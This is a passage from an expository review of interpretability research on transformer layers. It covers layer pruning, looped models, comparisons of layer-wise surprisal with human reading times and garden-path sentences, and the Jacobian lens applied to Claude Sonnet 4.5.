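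Later layers also have weak effects in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which covers models with up to 15 billion parameters, reports that skipping later layers has little effect on the layers after them, and that the difference between early and late layers grows with model size. In models that don't work from left to right, it finds a second region of weak effects near the bottom.

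### More layers, smaller steps

If extra layers allowed a model to build more abstract features, a deep model should contain vectors with no counterpart in a shallow one. Csordás and colleagues looked for them by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, over 1,300 maps in all. The error of a map f is

‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of 28 would correspond roughly to layer 24 of 48. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. They tested only one pair of models because the maps took 80 GPU-days to train. A hierarchy in which each level takes up more layers in the larger model would also produce this pattern. The maps are evidence against the narrower idea that a deeper model repeats the shallow model's layers and then adds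 new levels on top.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared more models. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turn each token's vector by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers turn almost all of the vectors by similar small angles. Only 0.4% of the vectors stop changing early, apparently those for the first tokens of documents. Many more would do so if simple inputs needed fewer levels of abstraction. Across the Pythia family, the average turn per middle layer shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

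Small steps could mean that the layers follow one smooth path toward the answer, or that each makes its own noisy estimate and the errors partly cancel. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two by how fast the loss should fall with depth. If each of L layers contributes an independent error of size 1/L, the errors add up to √L × 1/L, or 1/√L. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/L. On a smooth path, a fully trained layer's error is only about 1/L², which makes the total error L^(−3/2) and this part of the loss proportional to 1/L³. Doubling the depth would then cut it to an eighth instead of a half.

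From about 200 data points on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.2, give or take 0.3, which favours averaging. The estimate depends on a formula for the loss that they proposed without deriving it. Their small test networks also gave an exponent near 1 on a smooth path when training was incomplete. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same numbers.

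Averaging might also explain why Sun and colleagues did so much damage when they replaced layers with copies of a single layer. Identical layers make identical errors, which don't cancel. But the replacement would do just as much damage if the original layers did different jobs.

Liu and colleagues reject a hierarchy in which every layer adds a new level, but not one in which each group of layers does. They gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, and restored one vector at a time to see which brought back "Seattle". Two groups of layers stood out. The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the landmark, and the later one to extract the city. Layers within a group could share a job and average out their errors, while the second group builds on the first. Deleting one layer would then do little harm, even though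 the model builds its answer in stages.

### Where one missing layer does serious damage

Mathematical performance is much less robust than these averages suggest. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing a critical layer from Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B cut performance on maths problems by 60–80%, while the worst losses on factual questions were 10–30%. When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, which tests maths.

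Answer length explains part of the difference. Suppose a damaged model still picks the same token as the intact model 95% of the time. Over a 50-token solution, the chance that every token stays the same is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Not every change is a mistake, but one wrong digit can make the final answer wrong. On multiple-choice maths questions, which require no written solution, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing an early layer from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score by at most six to eight percentage points.

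Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed this complication in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* by scoring only the first token of the answer to questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still lowered accuracy substantially on 200 such questions, and much the same layers mattered for GSM8K. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 of 28 sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in code. News summaries remained largely stable in all three models they tested, except when removing a layer disrupted text generation in general.

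Retraining repairs some skills better than others. After losing a quarter of its layers and training on the original model's answers, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its performance on classification tests, but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer. Training directly on GSM8K solutions raised a pruned version's GSM8K score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

A layer can be indispensable without any other layer building on it, so these losses don't establish the hierarchical account, though they resemble the collapse it predicts. If layer 23 alone tracked open brackets and directly raised the score of the closing one, removing it would have the same effect. The parallel run is better evidence of composition, because every layer is present and only the order is gone. It doesn't separate the effect on arithmetic from the accumulation of errors over a long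 solution, but running the layers in parallel on single-token sums would.

### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Some recent models reuse a group of layers several times in each forward pass. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines the basic form as

h(r+1) = F(h(r))

where F is the whole group and r counts the loops. Four layers run eight times give 32 steps with only four sets of weights. If transformers mainly refine a guess, this design should suit them, since it applies the same correction again and again.

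*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four such models: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to loop. In all but Ouro, the vectors soon settle into a cycle in which each layer has its own state that barely changes from one loop to the next. These three models also receive the original input again at every loop, so they are closer than an ordinary transformer to Goodman's reader, who can check a guess against the print.

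The layers within a loop do different things. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In every loop of Ouro, which was trained with loops from the start, this spread rises and falls much as it does across all the layers of an ordinary Llama. Parcae's loops likewise resemble the full stack of a matching model that runs its layers only once. Huginn's loops resemble no known ordinary model, perhaps because it rescales the stream at every layer. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) also lists settling and the replay of ordinary stages as common findings in research on looped models.

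Other measurements suggest that looped models build meaning within a loop and refine their guesses between loops. Generally, probes for the answers to science questions work best in the middle of a loop, and the logit lens works best near the end. In Huginn, probe accuracy also rises over about the first ten loops and then levels off.

Ouro has no separate output layers, so each loop ends close to a readable prediction. The early layers of the next loop then move the vector away from that form, and lens accuracy falls before it recovers. If the lens is right, Ouro turns a finished guess back into an intermediate representation and forms it again, rather than simply adjusting it. But the guess could also remain in directions that the lens barely reads.

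Extra loops help only if the process stays stable. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with up to 16 loops, using a single number to control how much of the state carries over. With that number at 0.25, predictions stayed steady well beyond 16 loops. At 1.0, the vectors kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse.

Csordás and colleagues had already tried MoEUT, a model with shared layers, on arithmetic. In the four examples they inspected, it used the problem's tokens through more of its layers than a standard transformer did. On a test with longer multiplication and division problems, MoEUT scored 63% and the standard transformer 48% when both were trained to predict only the answers. When they were also trained to predict the questions, MoEUT scored 36% and the standard transformer 41%.

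## Layers compared with human reading times and misread sentences

Researchers can use reading times to test the analogy between a transformer's layers and stages of reading. Psychologists have measured how long people spend on each word of novels, news articles and stories. Researchers can check whether the words that slow people down are also words that some layer of a transformer predicts badly. If layers correspond to stages of reading, the lower layers should match people's fastest responses and the upper layers their slower ones.

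### Surprisal at each layer

The usual link between a model and a reading time is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Suppose that after "Denise was stuck in a", a model gives "jam" a probability of 1/4 and "lift" a probability of 1/64. "Jam" then has a surprisal of 2 bits and "lift" has a surprisal of 6 bits. For a word made of several tokens, researchers add the tokens' surprisals. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, less predictable words take more effort to process. In large English datasets, the extra reading time grows roughly in proportion to surprisal.

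With a lens, we can compute a surprisal for each layer. In the three-layer toy model, "Paris" has a probability of 0.11 after layer 1, 0.38 after layer 2 and 0.79 after layer 3, so its surprisal falls from 3.2 bits to 1.4 and then 0.3. The lens computes these probabilities from the vector at the word before "Paris", where the model makes its prediction.

Researchers test how well one layer's surprisal matches human reading times by fitting two regressions to those times. The first uses the length and frequency of the word and its neighbours, along with the surprisal of the two words before it, because a difficult word often slows the reading of the next one. The second adds the surprisal of the word itself. The gain in log-likelihood measures how much that layer's surprisal improves the fit.

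In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used this method to revisit the finding that larger models predict text better than smaller ones, but their final-layer surprisal often fits human reading times worse. The study covered 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and four kinds of human data. The first, gaze duration, is the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it, typically about 200 milliseconds. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. The last, the N400, is an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

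The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, for two texts that researchers had tested in more than one way. The surprisals come from the tuned lens.

| Text and human measure | Lowest fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Top fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| UCL sentences, gaze duration | 16.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
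| UCL sentences, N400 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |

Early layers fit the gaze and self-paced data best, and late layers fit the Maze and N400 data best, even on the same text. The choice of layer also explains much of the puzzle about size. When Kuribayashi and colleagues compared each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted at least as well as smaller ones.

The pattern has exceptions. For the N400 data on the UCL sentences, the best fit is in the lowest fifth of the layers with the logit lens but in the top fifth with the tuned lens. In another dataset, which recorded gaze and N400 from the same people at the same time, the N400 matched later layers than gaze did, but not the last ones. The pattern also did not appear for two slower measures: the time people spend on a word when they return to it, and the P600, a later brain response.

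Even where the pattern holds, it may have little to do with stages of processing. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, while surprisal from late layers resembles that of the best large model. The early layers' advantage was greatest on long, rare words, which large models predict more confidently than people seem to. An early layer might therefore fit gaze durations for the same reason a complete small model does, because its predictions make less use of the context. The fit would then be evidence of how much context people use in the first 200 milliseconds, but not that layer 5 does what a reader does at that moment.

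The results look most like Stanovich's model of reading, in which fluent adults recognise words quickly with little help from the sentence and use context more in slower processes. They don't support Gough's one-way sequence, because even a bigram model predicts a word from its context.

### The word itself or a guess about it

Surprisal compresses a vector into one number. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) instead gave the whole vector to a linear regression. They used eye-tracking data in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, and vectors from mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector.

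For the first fixation, when the eyes first land on a word, the vectors from layer 2 worked best on the English passages of the Provo corpus. They reduced the mean squared error by 17.9, compared with 2.3 for ordinary surprisal. For gaze duration, the vectors' advantage was proportionally smaller, at 57 against 40, and the results varied widely between parts of the data. For total reading time, which includes later returns to the word, surprisal did better, at 291 against 198, but the vectors did better on a second set of English passages. In the other languages, surprisal often did as well as the vectors or better, especially for gaze duration and total reading time.

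The vectors carry different information from surprisal, even though this result appears to confirm that early layers match early reading. Tsipidi and colleagues took each vector at the word people were reading, whereas surprisal comes from the position before it. A layer-2 vector still contains much of the word's identity, including clues to its grammatical category and how common it is. Its success therefore suggests that properties of the word on the page affect the first fixation in ways that length and frequency don't capture. That is closer to Gough's decoding than to Goodman's guessing, though it doesn't show that readers go through Gough's stages.

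When Tsipidi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the same model, surprisal from the last few layers usually predicted reading times best, the opposite of the main result in the 2025 study. So even within one model, the claim that early layers fit fast reading can hold for the vectors but not for the lens's predictions.

A vector with thousands of numbers also gives a regression many chances to find useful patterns. Tsipidi and colleagues penalised large coefficients, tested each regression on new passages and showed that the regressions fit shuffled reading times less well. They lacked the resources to repeat the analysis with untrained networks. In another comparison of this type, untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit.

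### Readers with smaller vocabularies

Stanovich's model holds that readers who struggle to recognise words rely more on context. If so, their early eye movements should match layers that use more context. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) examined this in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, with data from about 1,000 people reading English as a second language. They compared readers in the top and bottom quarters on a vocabulary test, using logit-lens surprisal from 12 models.

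For each group, Hayakawa and Saggion averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers whose surprisal improved the fit more, and divided by the number of layers to get a relative depth between 0 and 1. For gaze duration, this depth was greater for readers with smaller vocabularies in 10 of the 12 models, as Stanovich's model predicts. For total time on a word, it was greater in only 4. The researchers suggest that weaker readers may draw on context during their first pass over a word, while stronger readers have caught up in their use of context by the time they finish with it.

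The average difference for gaze duration was only 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model, and Gemma 3 4B alone contributed 40% of the total. The difference between the two measures was more consistent. Among readers with large vocabularies, total time matched deeper layers than gaze duration did in all 12 models, by 0.05 on average. Hayakawa and Saggion caution against treating a layer as a specific stage of human thought or greater depth as a sign of greater difficulty.

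### The depth at which a prediction changes

All these comparisons choose a layer, or an average layer, for a whole dataset. But two words can have the same final surprisal and reach it by different routes. If refining a prediction resembles the work of reading, people should spend longer on words whose predictions change late. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested this with a measure they call resolution depth:

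D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, s₀ is its surprisal before the first layer, and vᵢ is the relative depth of the midpoint between readings i − 1 and i. D is therefore the average depth at which the surprisal changes. Suppose a four-layer model lowers one word's surprisal from 12 bits to 4, 3, 2 and 2, and another's from 12 to 11, 10, 4 and 2. The midpoints are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, so D is 0.2 for the first word and 0.6 for the second, although both end at 2 bits.

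Across eight English datasets and ten models, people read words with a high D more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D, and they also slowed down on the following word. For GPT-2 on one collection of news articles, a one standard deviation increase in D went with 0.6–1.3% more time on the word and 1.1–1.6% more on the next. The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, and it did not appear with untrained networks.

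But the effect is small and uneven. D adds about 2% as much to the prediction of reading times as final surprisal does. GPT-2's gain comes almost entirely from the news articles, and Pythia's from the Natural Stories. If the eight datasets are treated as a sample of possible texts, the average gain could easily be zero. Another reason for doubt is that the study used the publicly released tuned lenses, which the latest version of the paper that introduced the method describes as severely undertrained.

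Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations. Reading a word may take people more effort when predicting it requires more computation, in which case we could learn something about the process of reading from the layers. Or the probability that governs human reading may lie between the probabilities from different layers, and D merely helps estimate it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because averaging a word's surprisal over all the layers, which ignores their order, recovers much of D's information. Prediction depth, the layer at which the model's top guess stops changing, added nothing.

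### Competing answers in five tasks

In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked whether, in tasks other than reading, changes across layers predict human responses better than the final output alone does. They compared models with people on five tasks, most of which have an attractive wrong answer that competes with the right one.

| Task | What people did | Attractive wrong answer |
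| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall the capital of a country or US state | Typed the name | The largest city, such as Chicago for Illinois |
| Recognise the capital | Chose between two cities | The largest city |
| Classify an animal | Moved a mouse to one of two categories | For a whale, "fish" |
| Judge a logical argument | Chose "valid" or "invalid" | The answer that fits existing beliefs |
| Recognise an object in a distorted picture | Chose among 16 categories | None |

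For text, they applied the logit lens to 18 models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the log probability of the tempting wrong answer from that of the right one, so a negative difference means the wrong answer is more probable. Their "change of mind" score measures how far this difference rises from its lowest negative value by the final layer, counting only the rise up to zero. If the difference falls to −2 in the middle layers and ends at 3, the score is 2. If it ends at −1.5, the score is 0.5. A second score records the layer from which the right answer stays more probable.

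The middle layers of OLMo 2 13B, for example, tended to favour the largest city, and the later layers switched to the capital. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the largest city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. Across the tasks, both scores were generally higher when there was an attractive wrong answer, except for the change-of-mind score on logical arguments.

Hu and colleagues tested whether changes across layers help explain what people do. They first predicted human accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements from several properties of the final output, including its uncertainty and the probability of the right answer. They then added one measure of change across layers at a time. This improved the predictions in many cases, and it also did so when the initial predictions used the middle layer instead of the last.

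The layers improved predictions more for some tasks and models than for others. In an analysis of the logical arguments with Llama 2, confidence summed over the layers of the 7B model improved predictions of human accuracy, but no measure from the 13B model did. All the Llama 2 models answered those questions at about chance. For the distorted pictures, the larger of two image transformers gave the most consistent results. Its uncertainty, summed over layers, improved predictions of accuracy in 94% of comparisons and of response time in 71%.

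The switch from Chicago to Springfield resembles the way Goodman's reader guesses and then corrects the guess, and the way candidates compete in the interactive activation model until one wins. But Chicago could rank highly in the middle layers because the model has retrieved facts about Illinois, before it has any guess about the capital. The logit lens probably couldn't distinguish this from an early guess that was later corrected.

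A good fit to human responses does not show that people and models share a mechanism either. Word length also predicts reading time, but it is not a model of the mind. Rare words and misleading questions may be hard for people and transformers for different reasons. Hu and colleagues say their results predict human responses but do not yet explain them. They suggest testing whether people under time pressure give answers closer to those of early layers. Riccio and Maturo propose changing how much computation a prediction needs while keeping its final probability fixed.

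### Sentences that invite a wrong first reading

Garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, separate guessing from revising more clearly than ordinary text does. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most people first assume that the girl fed a lamb. The word "remained" shows that someone instead fed the lamb to the girl.

In the serial account that Lyn Frazier developed in the late 1970s, the reader builds one structure at a time, starting with the simplest, and repairs it or starts again when a word doesn't fit. In constraint-based models, the reader weighs several structures in parallel, using grammar, plausibility and how often each verb appears in each construction. A word like "remained" then shifts weight to another reading that was already available.

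Surprisal suits the parallel account. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", a reader gives 98% of the weight to the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb and 2% to the one in which someone feeds the lamb to her. "Remained" is impossible on the first reading and has a probability of 5% on the second. Its probability is therefore 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, which is a surprisal of 10 bits. In the unambiguous version, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained", the probability is 5% and the surprisal is 4.3 bits. If the reader only shifts the weights, the ambiguity should slow the reader by as much as 5.7 bits of surprisal would anywhere else. A reader who has to rebuild the sentence should take longer.

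In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) made this comparison layer by layer in 19 models. They used human data from a self-paced reading experiment with more than 2,000 people and 120 pairs of sentences, covering five kinds of difficult construction. From ordinary sentences, they estimated how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time. They then used that estimate to calculate how much the ambiguity should slow people down at the critical word and the one after it.

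The predicted slowdown was close to zero for early layers, probably because these layers depend on nearby words, and "the lamb remained" looks normal without the start of the sentence. Later layers came closer to the human slowdown, but every layer of every model underestimated it.

A second analysis measured how well each layer's surprisal fitted the reading times themselves. The fit around the critical word of the ambiguous sentences improved with depth in 88 of the 95 combinations of model and construction. For Pythia 12B on sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, the correlation between depth and fit was 0.88. It was −0.83 around the same word in the unambiguous versions, so early layers fitted those better, as they do ordinary text.

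Kuribayashi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people read in two modes, usually processing sentences shallowly but switching to a deeper, slower mode when a sentence stops making sense. A transformer applies all its layers to every token, so it can't switch modes this way. The difference between the first and last layers' predictions might still show how much a prediction needs revising, so the researchers also used it to estimate reading times. This worked fairly well for the sentences as a whole, but the slowdown it predicted for the ambiguity was less than 10 milliseconds. Revision across layers therefore poorly matches what people do when they misread a sentence.

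The missing time looks more like the repair in Frazier's account than like a parallel reader shifting weight between interpretations. It doesn't prove that people read serially, because a parallel reader might also need extra time to promote an interpretation that had almost no weight. But the forward pass becomes harder to treat as a complete model of how people recover from a misreading.

### Whether the model holds both readings

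Human reading times can't show how a model represents an ambiguous sentence. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, examined models' internal workings using incomplete sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song". A full stop can follow if the guitarist simply knows the song, while "was too long" can follow if the song is the subject of a new clause. The probabilities of these continuations show which reading the model treats as more likely.

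To find the causes of that preference, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an internal vector into a small number of features that researchers can interpret. Many of the features that influenced the continuation concerned grammatical structure, but some reflected heuristics unrelated to grammar. Most of the active features supported one reading, while some supported the other at the same time. This is closer to the constraint-based models, in which a less likely reading keeps some weight, than to Frazier's model, in which the reader pursues only one.

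Hanna and Mueller found less evidence of repair. When they asked the models follow-up questions about the sentences' meaning, the models did not reuse the features that had determined the continuation. A model could therefore predict the right next word using a representation of the sentence's structure that it does not use to answer questions about the sentence.

The architecture also prevents the model from repairing a misreading by changing its vectors at "song" when "was" arrives. If features for both readings are already present at "song", the model can, at "was", strengthen those for the correct reading. Otherwise, it has to work out the structure from whatever information remains in the earlier vectors.

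### Context that arrives too late

A model can also misread a word when the clue comes before it. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) give the example of a prompt in which John sets off to fish and walks to the bank, followed by the question of whether he can use an ATM there. A model may answer "yes" if it has not interpreted "bank" as a riverbank. The fishing trip comes before "bank", so attention can carry that information to the word, whereas Denise's boss appears only after "jam".

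A model can misread a word if it doesn't work out the word's meaning in time. Lepori and colleagues propose that such errors are like race conditions, bugs in which one part of a program reads a value before another part has finished updating it. Suppose, with made-up layer numbers, that a model needs the layers up to layer 20 to mark "bank" as the side of a river, but the final question mark takes information from "bank" at layer 15. The question mark then receives the unfinished meaning, and later updates to "bank" don't help unless a later layer takes information from "bank" again. Lepori and colleagues report both correlational and causal evidence for this hypothesis and suggest ways to intervene while the model is running.

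This kind of error is hard to explain if layers only make small corrections to a prediction. The answer depends on an intermediate result, the meaning of "bank", being ready when another position uses it, which is the kind of dependence the hierarchical account describes. This dependence also limits refinement, since a correction at "bank" is of little use if it comes after the last layer that reads from that position. Csordás and colleagues found that the upper half of the layers in Llama 3.1 70B has little effect on later tokens, so in that model the correction might have to come in the lower half.

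No classic model of reading fails in quite this way. In Gough's model, each stage starts only after the stage below it finishes. In Rumelhart's model, knowledge about meaning can return to the common store and revise an earlier hypothesis. A transformer passes information upward as Gough's model does, but a layer processes the question mark before later layers have finished processing "bank".

### A blend of two country names

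The features for both readings of a garden-path sentence suggest that a model can keep alternatives open. An experiment with an artificial input gives a different result. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced a token's initial vector with a mixture of the vectors for two country names. With a and b as those vectors and w as a number between 0 and 1, such a mixture has the form

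wa + (1 − w)b

so if the countries were France and Japan, a w of 0.7 would give 70% of France's vector and 30% of Japan's. In the early layers, the model's internal state followed the mixture smoothly, as one would expect if those layers mostly passed on what they received. From about 38% of the way up the stack, the state sat near one country or the other.

A small change in the mixture can thus have little effect on the middle layers, or it can switch them from one country to the other. The interactive activation model behaves similarly when unclear print partly activates two words. The words inhibit each other, so a small advantage for one can grow until it dominates. The transformer settles on one country without feedback, as the mixture passes through one layer after another. Frazier's reader also commits to a single interpretation, but of a sentence's structure, whereas this experiment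 concerns the identity of one word.

Settling on one country would be useful if later layers need a single country to work with, for example to look up its capital. That fits the hierarchical account better than gradual correction through to the last layer. But no ordinary text contains a token that is 70% France and 30% Japan, so the layers may only be moving an unfamiliar vector toward one that occurred in training. Gurnee and colleagues are unsure whether the competition they observe among concepts in the middle layers resembles "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing change that some neuroscientists associate with conscious access in the brain. An ambiguous word such as "bank", before the sentence has given any clue to its meaning, would be a more natural test, because a model that settled on one meaning there would often have to undo the choice a few words later.

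## The Jacobian lens and the content of the middle layers

A vector in the middle layers may hold information for later layers to use, such as which country a sentence is about, that the logit lens misses and the tuned lens skips. The Jacobian lens is meant to read that information. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which also contains the experiment with blended country names. They used it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

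### From a small change to a word

A slight change to the vector h at one layer and position shifts the final vector at that position. It also shifts the final vectors at later positions, because attention carries information forward. If the change is small enough, the shift in each final vector is approximately the change in h multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Each entry in the matrix gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in h changes.

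Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. They averaged them over the texts, over the positions where the change could happen, and over the same and later positions where it could have an effect. That leaves one matrix J for each layer. With lens(h) for the logit lens, the new lens is

jacobian(h) = lens(hJ)

If J left every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the logit lens. J requires no training, unlike the tuned lens's matrix A, which is trained to match the model's output.

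The method also gives each token a direction at every layer, called its lens vector. Adding a little of the lens vector for "orange" to the residual stream makes the model, on average, more likely to output "orange" now or later.

In an invited review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why later tokens matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up facts about Jordan at his surname, before anything in the text indicates that the sentence needs a sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan", so a next-token lens is unlikely to show it, but the word is quite likely to appear later. Nanda concludes from the paper's tests that counting later tokens accounts for most of the gain over the logit lens. Versions of the Jacobian lens that covered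 only the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens, although they were reportedly easier to interpret in earlier layers.

### Why it reads "France" where a fitted lens reads "Paris"

A small example shows how the average derivative differs from a lens fitted to the output. Suppose that one number in the vector, France, is 1 in 5% of contexts and 0 in the rest. The residual stream carries it unchanged to the top, and on the way a later layer adds a second number:

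Paris = max(0, 4(France − 0.5))

Paris is therefore 2 when France is 1, and 0 when France is 0. For simplicity, the unembedding uses each number as the score of the token with that name.

A regression over many contexts fits the line Paris = 2 × France through these two cases. Given a vector with France at 1, it predicts 2 for Paris and 1 for France, so its top token is "Paris". The model will output "Paris", but it hasn't yet computed that answer at this layer.

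The derivative depends on the context. Where France is 0, raising it to 0.01 leaves it far below the threshold of 0.5, so Paris doesn't move and the derivative is 0. Where France is 1, raising it to 1.01 takes Paris from 2 to 2.04, so the derivative is 4. The average is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.2

The derivative of France with respect to itself is 1 in every context. For the same vector, the Jacobian lens gives France 1 and Paris 0.2, so its top token is "France".

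This depends on France being rare. If France were 1 in 30% of contexts, the average derivative would be 1.2 and the Jacobian lens would output "Paris" as well. The lens filters out later computation that happens only in unusual contexts, but not computation that happens in most texts.

The same contrast appears in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens did worse than both. On a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence and the logit lens showed mostly noise, while the Jacobian lens showed a coherent series of intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens needed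 only ten texts to outperform the other two.

The ranking of the lenses nearly reverses for next-token prediction. The tuned lens matches the model's output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the stack. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poorer match an advantage, and a causal intervention supports their view. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

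### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at 25 evenly spaced layers and divided the stack into three regions. In roughly the first 38% of the stack, the readings are mostly uninterpretable. From there to about 92% of the way through, they name concepts that often persist over many tokens. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to produce.

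One example shows how the middle and final layers differ. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the top tokens in the middle layers included "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first in a range of layers. "Orange" is neither in the sentence nor a sensible way to continue it. In the final layers, the lens showed "edly", the rest of the word. Without such an instruction in the prompt, the target concept almost never appeared.

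The boundaries come from several measures. One checks whether the lens vectors of two layers arrange the vocabulary in the same way, for instance with "dog" close to "cat" in both. It divides the layers into a block covering roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short block at the top. Four other measures change at similar depths.

| Measure | Below about 38% | Middle layers | Last few layers |
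| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often a top reading matches the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps steeply |
| How far a few tokens stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same token stays on top at nearby positions | Little more than by chance | Well above chance | Falls back toward chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors cover | Small | Most | Rises further |

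Excess kurtosis is zero for scores that follow a bell curve and large when a few scores lie far outside it, so a value near zero suggests that the lens is returning noise. The percentages are only approximate boundaries, because with only 25 layers sampled, a gradual change can look sudden. Gurnee and colleagues report that some models change more gradually.

### How much the middle layers hold

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough combination of lens vectors could reproduce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combined only a few lens vectors at a time, with positive weights. They use the name J-space for the set of vectors that these small combinations can produce. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were typically active beyond what chance would produce. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in the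 model's internal vectors, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

Twenty-five lens vectors represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked highly at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two did in any single layer. When the list had 80 words from one category, almost all of them ranked highly after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model had apparently represented the category, which the lens could show only as separate words.

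A word can also play different roles at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country described or a different one, and removed the lens vector for "France" from some of the middle layers. Removing it between 75% and 92% of the way through the model made "France" a less likely answer in both tasks, as one would expect if these layers hold a draft of the answer.

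Removing it between 38% and 54% had almost no effect on naming the country. In the avoidance task, however, the model wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Disturbing the lens vector of another concept of the same kind by the same amount had a much smaller effect. If "France" were an early guess at the answer, deleting it should have made that answer less likely. The result, from 63 such sentences, makes more sense if the lower middle layers record what the sentence is about and later layers use that record to rule the country out. The hierarchical account predicts this kind of intermediate record, but a lens can't distinguish it from an early guess because "France" would appear in both cases.

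### Changing the language of a passage

Other experiments tested which tasks use the concepts that the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with a question or instruction, and swapped the amounts of the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". A vector that contained 3 units of the first and 0.5 of the second would then contain 0.5 and 3, with everything else unchanged.

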